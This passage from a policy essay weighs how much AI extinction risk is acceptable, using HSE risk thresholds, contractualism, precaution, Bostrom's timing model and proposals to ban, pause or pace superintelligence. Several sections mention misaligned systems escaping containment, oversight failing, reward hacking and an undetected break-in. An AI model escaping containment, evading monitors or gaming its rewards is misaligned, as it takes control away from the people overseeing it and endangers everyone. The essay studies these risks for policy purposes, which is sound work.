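Hansson proposes a different test, under which a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed to it. Driving roughly passes, since most people who face the risk also travel by road or buy food that came by road. AI development does less well because a few companies create most of the risk and their owners stand to gain a great deal, while a farmer who has never used a chatbot could die along with everyone else. The companies could come closer to passing by sharing the gains more widely, but this would not make their systems safer.

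### The limit a safety regulator uses

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates the risks that work creates in Britain, uses thresholds in practice. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into three regions:

| Region | Yearly risk of death to a member of the public | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
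| Tolerable | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually no further action, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. HSE bases its upper limits on the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Below those limits, it mainly compares costs with benefits. The framework therefore gives people a right against large risks and judges smaller ones by something like expected harm. The document is now archived, but HSE said in 2025 that it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

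In the example of the misaligned system, each person faces a 2% chance of death, which is 200 times HSE's limit for the public. To meet the limit with the same 20% chance of misalignment, the developer would need a container that fails at most once in 2,000 times. The developer could also keep the same container and cut the chance of misalignment to one in 1,000, or cut both the chance of misalignment and the container's failure rate by a factor of about 14.

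Those figures are invented, but some people in the industry give equally alarming estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about 1% a year, or 100 times HSE's limit. Axios compares this to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

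The comparison with HSE's limit is loose, however, because the limit is for a year and the 2% is for building one system. If that risk were spread over 20 years, it would be about 0.1% a year, or ten times the limit. If developers built ten such systems in one year, the total risk would be about 18%.

The example also assumes that a containment failure kills everyone, though nobody is known to have died in the 2026 incidents. If only one failure in 200 killed everyone, the 2% would fall to 1 in 10,000, which is HSE's limit.

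HSE also has much better evidence about the risks it regulates. For example, it could count deaths from gas in Britain in the late 1990s and put the yearly risk to the public at 1 in 1,510,000. Nobody can estimate the risk of human extinction by counting past cases, and Axios points out that a figure of 10% may be little more than a researcher's shorthand for enormous uncertainty. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, finds that limits on risk are more principled than limits on what an AI system can do, but harder to apply.

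HSE describes its limits as guidelines that "rarely bite", because most industries do much better and public concern often decides the matter first. Under its separate criterion for accidents at major industrial sites, a chance of more than 1 in 5,000 a year of killing 50 or more people is intolerable. That figure comes from a study of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and HSE warns that it may not suit even burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. Extending it to eight billion deaths while holding the expected number of deaths constant would give a limit of about one in 800 billion a year, which no developer could show that a system met.

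A limit on acceptable extinction risk may date from the Manhattan Project, where some physicists wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes the novelist Pearl Buck's account of a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, and concludes that Compton probably accepted a risk of three in a million. By that standard, a 2% risk is more than 6,000 times too high. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, denied that there had ever been such a probability and said ignition was impossible.

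Bethe was right that it couldn't happen, but Häggström points out that the people in charge did not know this for certain. The physicists' report on the question called for further work, as did OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which found that the model was "probably" not yet able to copy itself and gather resources. The physicists at least had well-tested laws to calculate with. To show that an AI system met HSE's limit, a developer would need evidence of how likely the system is to be misaligned, how likely its container is to fail, and how often such a failure would kill people. Hubinger says that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, so the company seems unlikely to have this evidence for superintelligence.

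### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, an act is wrong if every set of principles allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time, rather than adding up small benefits to millions of people to outweigh a terrible loss to one. They therefore do not need to multiply a tiny probability by eight billion lives.

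Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. On the "ex post" version of their view, the relevant complaint belongs to whoever ends up harmed, however unlikely the harm was beforehand. This makes driving wrong, because somebody will die on the roads this year and will lose far more than anyone else would lose by walking. Partly for this reason, philosophers such as Johann Frick prefer the "ex ante" version, on which people compare their prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed.

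On the ex ante version of contractualism, a healthy 25-year-old with 60 years left to live has a serious complaint against a 2% chance of death, which shortens their life by 1.2 years on average. But suppose somebody else will die this year unless AI provides a cure. If the system has a 10% chance of finding one in time, and the cure would give the patient 20 more years, then the patient loses two years on average under a ban. The patient seems to have the stronger complaint, so contractualism could favour releasing the system.

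Contractualists might reply that imposing a risk on someone is worse than failing to rescue someone else. This common view would help the 25-year-old's case, but comparing complaints one at a time still ignores the difference between many deaths and extinction. If eight billion people each face a separate 2% chance of death, about 160 million will die and humanity will carry on. If they face a single 2% chance that everyone dies, humanity may end. Each person has the same complaint in both cases, yet most people would think the second is much worse. Comparing complaints also leaves out the people who would never be born if humanity ended, because they have no complaint at all.

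### Precaution

Roughly, under the precautionary principle, decision-makers should not choose a policy that has a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. The principle seems a natural fit for AI because regulators can apply it without knowing exact probabilities or letting ordinary benefits outweigh a catastrophe.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), objects that the principle's verdict depends on how many decisions one considers at a time. Suppose regulators forbid anything with more than a 1% chance of causing extinction, and each new model adds 0.05%. Every model passes, yet 40 of them together carry a risk of about 2%. A regulator who considers one model at a time should allow each, since it brings large benefits at very little risk, but a regulator who considers all 40 together should forbid them. The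 principle doesn't settle which approach is correct, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to take the short-term view, as they have with climate change.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whose work Vredenburgh was discussing, agree that this is a problem in politics, but say that an ideal use of the principle would eventually lead to a ban. They argue that each year of development makes society more dependent on AI and further development more likely, so regulators should count some of the later risk against the earlier decision. They add that the risk will eventually pass the limit, even if nobody can tell exactly when. The point about dependence is a good one. The second argument assumes that regulators should look at the accumulated risk, but Vredenburgh says the principle leaves that open.

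Regulators could resolve this by setting a risk budget for the whole field, as governments do for carbon emissions. With a total budget of 1%, they could approve 20 models at 0.05% each and then no more. They would still have to estimate each model's risk, which is just as difficult under HSE's limits.

If politicians won't act out of precaution, a ban may have to wait for a serious accident. Cappelen and colleagues suggest "accident leveraging", which means working hard for a ban after an accident. Vredenburgh imagines a regulator who leaves safety rules loose in the hope of an accident that makes a ban possible. That regulator would be using the victims merely as a means to help other people. Cappelen and colleagues answer that they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. But in their original paper, they also suggest that supporters of leveraging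 may have reason to prefer making companies pay for accidents afterwards over licensing models in advance, and they concede that this is less likely to prevent accidents. Vredenburgh's objection has some force against that suggestion.

### Jonas and the worse forecast

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that where a technology could threaten humanity's existence, people should give more weight to the worse forecast than to the better one. Modern technology has effects that nobody can fully predict, and some are irreversible. Jonas held that people may gamble with what is theirs, and sometimes must gamble with what belongs to others, but that nobody may stake the existence of humanity. A political leader may risk a nation's future to save it from destruction, but not merely to improve a life that is already good.

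Jonas's rule does not require an estimate of the probability, so it avoids disputes over whether it is 2% or 0.02%. The rule would also forbid building superintelligence just to make people richer. Its weakness is that people can imagine almost any technology ending the world. Without a test of which forecasts to take seriously, the rule would have stopped a great deal of harmless research.

Aaronson argues that AI could save humanity from other disasters. If one of these would kill everyone, refusing to build AI also risks humanity's existence. Jonas's rule then gives no clear answer unless one forecast of extinction has better support than the other. At present the forecast about AI probably does, since the 2026 incidents provide some evidence of how models and their containers fail. There is much less reason to think that humanity will die out without superintelligence, though better evidence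 could change this judgement.

### Testing the word "only"

None of these moral arguments favours restraint over other ways of removing the risk. If people have a complaint against a 2% chance of death, much better containment would address it just as well as a ban. The claim that restraint is the only dependable safeguard therefore needs separate support.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, provide a useful way to test it. (Cappelen and Hawthorne also helped to write the argument about the climber and the chalk.) They describe four ways in which humanity could survive for thousands of years:

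- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals do not lead them to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

A cultural plateau is a form of restraint, while containment and shutdown switches belong under oversight. Any one of the four is enough for survival, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues work out the risk for people with different opinions. In this table, each percentage is the chance that a safeguard works if the ones to its left have failed:

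| Opinion | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment is likeliest to work | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| A ban is likeliest to work | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The last column is the product of the chances of failure, which for the person who favours alignment is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. The calculation doesn't assume that the safeguards fail independently, but the figure for oversight has to be the chance of controlling systems that are already extremely powerful and misaligned, which is probably much lower than for ordinary ones.

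Small disagreements about each safeguard lead to a huge disagreement about the chance of destruction. The pessimist's estimate is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues think that strong optimism is unreasonable and that the risk is significant, say at least 5%.

Suppose the person who favours alignment wants to halve the 21.6% risk. It would be enough to raise the ban's chance of success from 20% to 60%, alignment's from 50% to 75%, or oversight's from 40% to 70%, because each change halves that safeguard's chance of failure. Restraint has no special status in this calculation. It becomes the only safeguard within people's power if alignment and oversight are certain to fail and nothing can improve their chances.

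Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to expect trouble with both. Companies will train AI systems to serve their own interests against those of other people, and the systems may compete with humanity for resources and control. A system that simply left humanity alone would not solve the problem for long, because developers would go back to building one they could use. Oversight would have to work for thousands of years, even though it relies on fallible people and devices. Even a developer with a perfectly safe system would be tempted to give up a little control for a lot more power.

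These are reasons to lower the estimates, but not to zero. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues say they have not proved that alignment will fail and do not claim that its chance of success is extremely low. They also accept a fifth possibility, raised by the philosopher Leonard Dung, in which many superintelligent systems exist and the aligned ones restrain the others. They agree that their figures are an upper bound on the risk because there may be other ways to survive that they have not thought of, though they doubt these would make much difference.

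A ban would have to last as long as oversight would, which is thousands of years. A ban with a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year would probably collapse within 1,000 years, just as a container that fails once in 1,000 runs would probably fail within 1,000 runs. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that none of their examples of societies learning from accidents has held back a technology for nearly that long. If the timescale makes oversight undependable, it probably makes restraint undependable too, and there may be no dependable safeguard at all.

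Restraint could still be the only safeguard a developer has at a given time. If a company's new system has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and its container would then fail one time in ten, the chance of a misaligned system escaping is 2%. The company can't lower that risk with alignment methods that nobody has invented yet. If it can't reduce the risk to a level it is morally allowed to impose on other people, it has to leave the system switched off. If training or testing the system would already expose people to much the same risk, the company should not build it until its safeguards improve.

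## What holding back would cost, and whom

A company that leaves a dangerous system switched off spares everyone the risk, but people will die of diseases that the system might have helped to cure. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses these deaths to argue against long delays. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise soon die, rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers do.

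### Forty years or 1,400

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that an aligned superintelligence could develop treatments that keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching the system has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

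(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means whenever *x* is below about 97%.

Bostrom's calculation shows only when the average life would get longer, and it counts only people who are already alive. He does not conclude from it that a 97% risk is acceptable. He adds in a footnote that *x* could also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. In that case, killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 42, and hardly anyone would accept that.

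The 97% also depends on how large the gain is. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. It falls too if people care less about distant years than about near ones. Someone who discounts the future by 3% a year gives a year of life in 2050 about half the weight of this one. For that person, 1,400 expected years are worth less than twice as much as 40, instead of 35 times as much. Bostrom's formula then gives these limits:

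| Yearly discount | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 1.5% | 61% |
| 3% | 44% |
| 5% | 32% |

Bostrom also considers the hope that life would get better as well as longer. If it became twice as good, the 44% would rise to 72%.

These figures assume that the treatments arrive on launch day. Bostrom expects medical advances from slightly weaker AI to take years, because of clinical trials and the time needed to reach patients worldwide. If superintelligence faced a similar delay of 20 years, the limit at a 3% discount would fall from 44% to 21%. Unlike the discount rate, which depends on how much one values distant years, the length of the delay is a factual question that nobody can yet answer.

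The calculation also includes no outcome worse than death. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that a system aligned only with its owners could leave everyone else in permanent servitude.

### How long to wait

Developers don't have to choose between launching now and never launching. Suppose safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, from 20% to 18% and then to 16.2%. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Without discounting, Bostrom's model implies that waiting is worthwhile as long as

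*p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) > *m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>.

Here *p* is the current risk, *r* is the rate at which it falls, *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate now and *m*<sub>1</sub> is the rate after a successful launch. Bostrom sets *m*<sub>0</sub> at 2.5%. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk is down to about 19%. That takes eight months from a starting risk of 20%, and more than nine years from 50%. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, someone facing a 20% risk should launch at once, because the risk falls too slowly to justify waiting.

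The 2.5% annual death rate overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom gets it by dividing 1 by 40 years, but it implies 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, more than three times the real number, because most people alive today are not about to die. With the real death rate of about 0.8%, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 6%, and the eight months become about 11 years. The difference matters less for very long delays, because today's population would grow old in the meantime.

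Bostrom also allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. But the allowance is modest. Discounting aside, a person with 40 years left and the attitude Bostrom assumes would accept the toss if winning gave them 102 years. Even with this allowance, a 3% discount and a better life afterwards, the best time to launch in the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is when the risk has fallen to roughly 20%, far more than any safety regulator would allow. This assumes that the risk starts higher than that and falls by a tenth each year.

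Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built the system, when they can test it directly and use it to help with the work. In one scenario the system is five years away. Once it exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then by 25% over the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause after the system is built is about nine months if the risk today is 20%, and about 16 months if it is 50%. In many scenarios it would be better still to build the system sooner and pause then.

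Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability, then being ready to slow down before full deployment. The length of the pause should depend on test results. He adds that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and says he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct.

A late pause would reduce the risk only if the finished and possibly misaligned system stayed contained while researchers studied it. In Bostrom's model, all the danger comes at launch and none during testing.

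*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) favours pausing early. In its main scenario, a month of delay is worth most at the start of a rapid rise in capabilities. From about month 16, delay does more harm than good, because the model already in use is dangerous and little risk remains for further research to prevent. The paper accepts that a later pause could be better if stronger models made safety research much more productive, as Bostrom expects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also argues against pausing late, because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. People who share all of Bostrom's values could take either side, since these are disagreements about facts.

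### Whether the patients have agreed

A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but Nate Soares and Yudkowsky write in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families and countrymen for a possible cure. Nobody has asked the families either. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and thinks the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000.

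The blogger Nicholas Decker believes the opposite. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he argues that people risk death every day for lesser pleasures, so they would surely accept some risk for immortality. Neither Häggström nor Decker offers survey evidence. Decker's claim is also only about "some risk", and someone who would accept a one in 10,000 chance of death might well refuse a one in five chance.

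People's answers would also depend on their circumstances. As Bostrom notes, those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch suits them better than it suits the young and comfortable. Many moral views give extra weight to the worst off, which strengthens the case for speed. This is a serious objection to restraint, because the people who call for delay may find it easier to wait than a cancer patient or a family without clean water. But being poor doesn't mean that someone has agreed to a gamble, and this one would also include the patient's grandchildren.

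In reply to a similar objection, Bostrom said that a patient can use an analysis of the risks no matter who makes the final decision. That is fair, but advanced AI is like a single operation on eight billion patients, and those who would refuse it can't opt out.

### Whether refusing to build has victims

The sick have not agreed to wait, either. Decker argues that inaction is a kind of action, and that extinction merely rearranges deaths that would happen anyway. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, doesn't go that far. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point.

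On a simple count of deaths, Barnett is right about both cases. Cutting the risk to eight billion people by ten percentage points would prevent 800 million expected deaths, while about 62 million people would die during a one-year delay. A cut of one point would prevent only 80 million, against about 620 million deaths in a decade of waiting. (Barnett says nearly a billion, which is too high at the present death rate.) Delay breaks even if each year of it cuts the risk by about 0.8 percentage points, assuming AI would otherwise have prevented every death.

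People who count deaths in this way mainly disagree about how much a year of delay would improve safety. Barnett thinks it would help very little. He considers extinction unlikely, and points out that planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them and fixed what went wrong. titotal, replying to Barnett, agrees that people adapt to a technology as it spreads, but notes that adapting is harder when the technology changes very fast. Learning from accidents is also impossible if the accident kills everyone.

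Counting deaths won't satisfy people who think it is worse to impose a risk than to fail to rescue someone. A developer that stays out of AI has not killed the patients it might have cured, just as a student who chooses law over medicine has not killed anyone. A government ban is harder to defend in this way, since it stops one person from helping another. But governments forbid ambulance drivers to drive through a crowd, however ill the patient is. Deaths during a delay still count against it, but more evidence about AI would not settle how much weight to give them.

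### Counting people who do not exist yet

The strongest reason for a long delay is that extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. *The standard case for delaying AI* describes the usual argument, in which the harm that delay does to people alive today is negligible compared with that loss. Bostrom made a version of this argument in 2003, showing that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

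Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, argues that someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait to deploy AGI until another year of safety research would improve the odds of survival by less than the yearly risk of some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. The table compares this rule with Bostrom's rule for people alive today, without discounting. The AI risk starts at 20%, and the other catastrophes are assumed to add up to 0.1% a year.

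| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best wait, counting only people alive today | Best wait, counting only humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None (launch at 20% risk) | 79 years (launch at 9%) |
| 10% | 8 months (launch at 19%) | 29 years (launch at 0.9%) |
| 50% | 2.6 years (launch at 3.4%) | 7 years (launch at 0.14%) |

The rows differ in how fast safety research works, and the columns differ in values. Two people in the same row therefore agree about every probability but still want to launch years or decades apart.

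The last column depends heavily on the other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delay tends to reduce the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with everything else, and to increase it if not, since superintelligence could help against most other threats. If those threats added up to 0.5% a year instead of 0.1%, the 29-year wait would shrink to 14 years, and the risk at launch would be 4.5%. Binder was surprised at how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors would accept higher risks.

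Barnett gives two reasons why the interests of future generations should not decide the question. Nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, and AI systems that destroyed humanity might build a flourishing civilisation of their own. The first is a good reason to distrust enormous numbers, but it is much easier to foresee whether humanity will still exist in 100 years than what it will be doing then. The second will comfort only people who would be content with that replacement. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* takes the opposite position to Bostrom's starting point, arguing that people are required, other things being equal, to create people who would have good lives.

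People can care about extinction without accepting that. Readers told Bostrom that living people want their children to do well and the world to carry on, and that adding up years of healthy life leaves this out. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but he had argued in the paper that concern for the young roughly cancels out, because the young also care about their parents and grandparents. That may be right for relatives who are alive now, but his calculation doesn't count the wishes of future people, so nothing in it offsets a parent's hope for great-grandchildren.

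### Other ways to the same cures

Soares and Yudkowsky call the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it a false one. They would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own, but they believe a rushed superintelligence would kill everyone, including the sick people it was meant to save. Their disagreement with Bostrom is largely about probabilities, because his calculation doesn't favour haste at a risk that high either. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 16 years, and if the risk never falls, it is best not to launch at all.

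In the meantime, Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers to keep working on gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI systems for medicine. For people who would die before the cures arrive, they recommend brain preservation, in the hope that later technology can revive them. They think preservation offers these people better odds than a rogue superintelligence would.

Barnett doubts that narrow systems would be enough. He argues that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners depended on other industries, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. AI that could do most kinds of work would speed up all those industries, while a better program for designing drugs would not. He also thinks the usefulness of general AI agents can't be separated from their danger.

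This is a good reason to expect slower progress without general AI, but it doesn't show that progress would stop. Even partial success would change how long a pause is worth making. In Bostrom's five-year scenario with a 50% risk today, the best pause grows from 16 months to more than six years if other medicine has already cut the death rate to the level he hopes for from superintelligence. He agrees that better life-extending medicine or brain preservation would justify waiting longer, but he notes that such medicine has advanced slowly so far and hardly anyone signs up for preservation.

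### Whether delay is reversible

If a delay turns out to be a mistake, governments can end it and developers can launch the system the next day, but nobody can reverse extinction. This is a strong argument for waiting, though it has limits, because people who die during the delay lose any benefit the system would have brought them.

The value of a delay depends on what people do with the time. Suppose a finished system has a 50% chance of being safe and otherwise will kill everyone. Launching it now gives people alive today an average of 700 more years of life. If developers instead spend five years finding out whether it is safe, and scrap it if it isn't, the average is about 695, because some 4% of people die in the meantime. By Bostrom's undiscounted measure, launching now is slightly better. If researchers could also repair a dangerous system within another ten years, the average would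 rise to about 1,300. Someone who cares about future generations would want the five-year test whether or not repair was possible, since the test removes a 50% chance of extinction.

A delay may also be hard to end. Bostrom fears that a short moratorium could become permanent, and compares this to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps putting off getting in. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always prefer to wait, while others grow old and die. The risk is greatest under a strict worldwide ban, because no country could continue development and show the others what they were missing.

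Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could leap forward when the pause ended, which may be more dangerous than steady progress. A pause could also cause a recession, prolong poverty or require an oppressive system of enforcement. It could push the work towards secret programmes, armies or less careful developers. He thinks a leading developer that slows down voluntarily would avoid many of these problems, because its pause would end when a rival caught up. But such a lead is currently a few months at most, so the pause would be short.

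## What the proposals for restraint would limit, and when

Because a company can't slow down alone for long, most proposals for restraint would have several companies or countries accept the same limits. The proposals differ in what they would limit and for how long.

Some proposals would ban a kind of system outright. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligence AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. That same month, September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and the British MP Alex Sobel proposed one in an Artificial Superintelligence Bill.

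A conditional prohibition forbids a kind of system until a stated condition holds. The best-known example is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

A pause stops work temporarily. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

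Pacing slows the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In the "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked for the means to do this. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed a three-step plan in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed their own limits in November.

If nobody learned anything new about safety in the next five years, a ban or a conditional prohibition would still be in force, but a six-month pause would have ended. Under a simple speed limit, companies would have built much stronger models, only somewhat later than they would have without it.

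| Proposal | Kind | What it would limit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Conditional prohibition | Superintelligence | No government has adopted it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Ban | Superintelligence and its "precursors" | Introduced, not law |
| Artificial Superintelligence Bill (UK) | Ban | Superintelligence | Introduced by a single MP, not law |
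| "Pacing the Frontier" | Preparation for pacing | Nothing yet | OpenAI and Anthropic endorse it |
| Amodei's plan | Pacing | The growth of capabilities | Anthropic has begun the first step |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Pacing | How far AI may exceed people | No agreed limits yet |

### Choosing what to limit

Superintelligence is hard to ban because a developer may not know that a system outperforms everyone at nearly everything until the system exists. A law that applies only at that point could come too late. The Sanders–Casar bill would therefore also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Any limit set safely below superintelligence risks banning existing systems, since nobody knows how far below is safe. Casar has since made a narrower ban a priority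 for the next Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same.

In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) would target only systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, and separates what governments should prohibit from what they should manage. The main thing to prohibit is a runaway to superintelligence, and the definitions used for that prohibition should be as crisp as possible. Powerful general systems already exist and involve many grey areas, so Aguirre would have strong institutions manage them.

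A precise definition needs something measurable, and Aguirre favours computation. Training a leading model takes a huge number of specialised chips, which are expensive, hard to make and easy to count. But developers learn to do more with the same chips. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a fixed cap would allow abilities that had once needed eight times as much computation as the cap.

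OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a different yardstick, called perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Suppose a model always gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in eight. Its perplexity is 8, because it is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. In general, if the model gives the *N* words of a text the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*N*</sub>, then

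loss = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)/*N*, and perplexity = *e*<sup>loss</sup>.

Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a perplexity limit would be a floor that developers agree not to go below. It would account for better methods as well as more chips. For this reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks perplexity is a much better measure than the amount of computation, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

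Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's own figures and explaining what the measure leaves out. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for things like solving science problems and writing working code. Perplexity measures only the first stage. Lorica (2026) gives an example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, so a perplexity limit would have treated them alike, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

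Kaplan also argues that such a limit would be easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. That could make models less safe, because rewards can teach a model to pursue the wrong thing, as they taught one agent to put a bucket over its head. Lorica notes that developers could also use the wait to find better training methods, which would let capabilities jump once the limit loosened.

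According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and detached from practical tests of what a model can do, and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Larsen and colleagues add that it is surely possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weak. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, though worse than other ways of pacing, and would use it as one measure among several. Limits on computation could fill the largest gap by covering reinforcement learning, which also uses chips.

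### When a limit would begin and end

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it. Scientists must reach a broad consensus that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", and the public must strongly support the decision. The second condition addresses much of the complaint that nobody has asked the people at risk, because even if every scientist considered a superintelligence safe, it would stay prohibited until the public wanted it.

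The word "controllably" may make the first condition impossible to meet. Aguirre thinks people might align a superintelligence but could not control one, and if he is right, the prohibition would be permanent. The statement also leaves open how many scientists make a consensus, and they are far from one now. Nate Soares describes experts as divided between those who see a 2% to 20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and those who put it above 90%.

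Altman and Brockman propose two principles, quoted in *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026): "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and a requirement to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grows and as people become more capable. Downes thinks this is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the second principle, which would stop a company that could not show its safeguards worked. But the proposal can't stop anyone until developers agree on the thresholds and on how to show that safeguards are sufficient.

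For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50, when the only safe thing is to stop. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

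Häggström supposes, optimistically, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the level of capability he fears. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days. The real delay would be shorter, because staff and older models could continue the research in the meantime.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Over six generations, that would add up to between 12 and 18 months at most. Amodei estimates that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. The legal wait might provide that much time, but Anthropic's voluntary one would not come close. Anthropic calls its wait an experiment and a first small step, and it is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least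 six weeks.

Fourteen days is also short compared with how long it has taken to discover what models did. Anthropic took about seven months to notice the January break-in. It has better monitors now, but a fixed wait ends whether or not they have detected anything.

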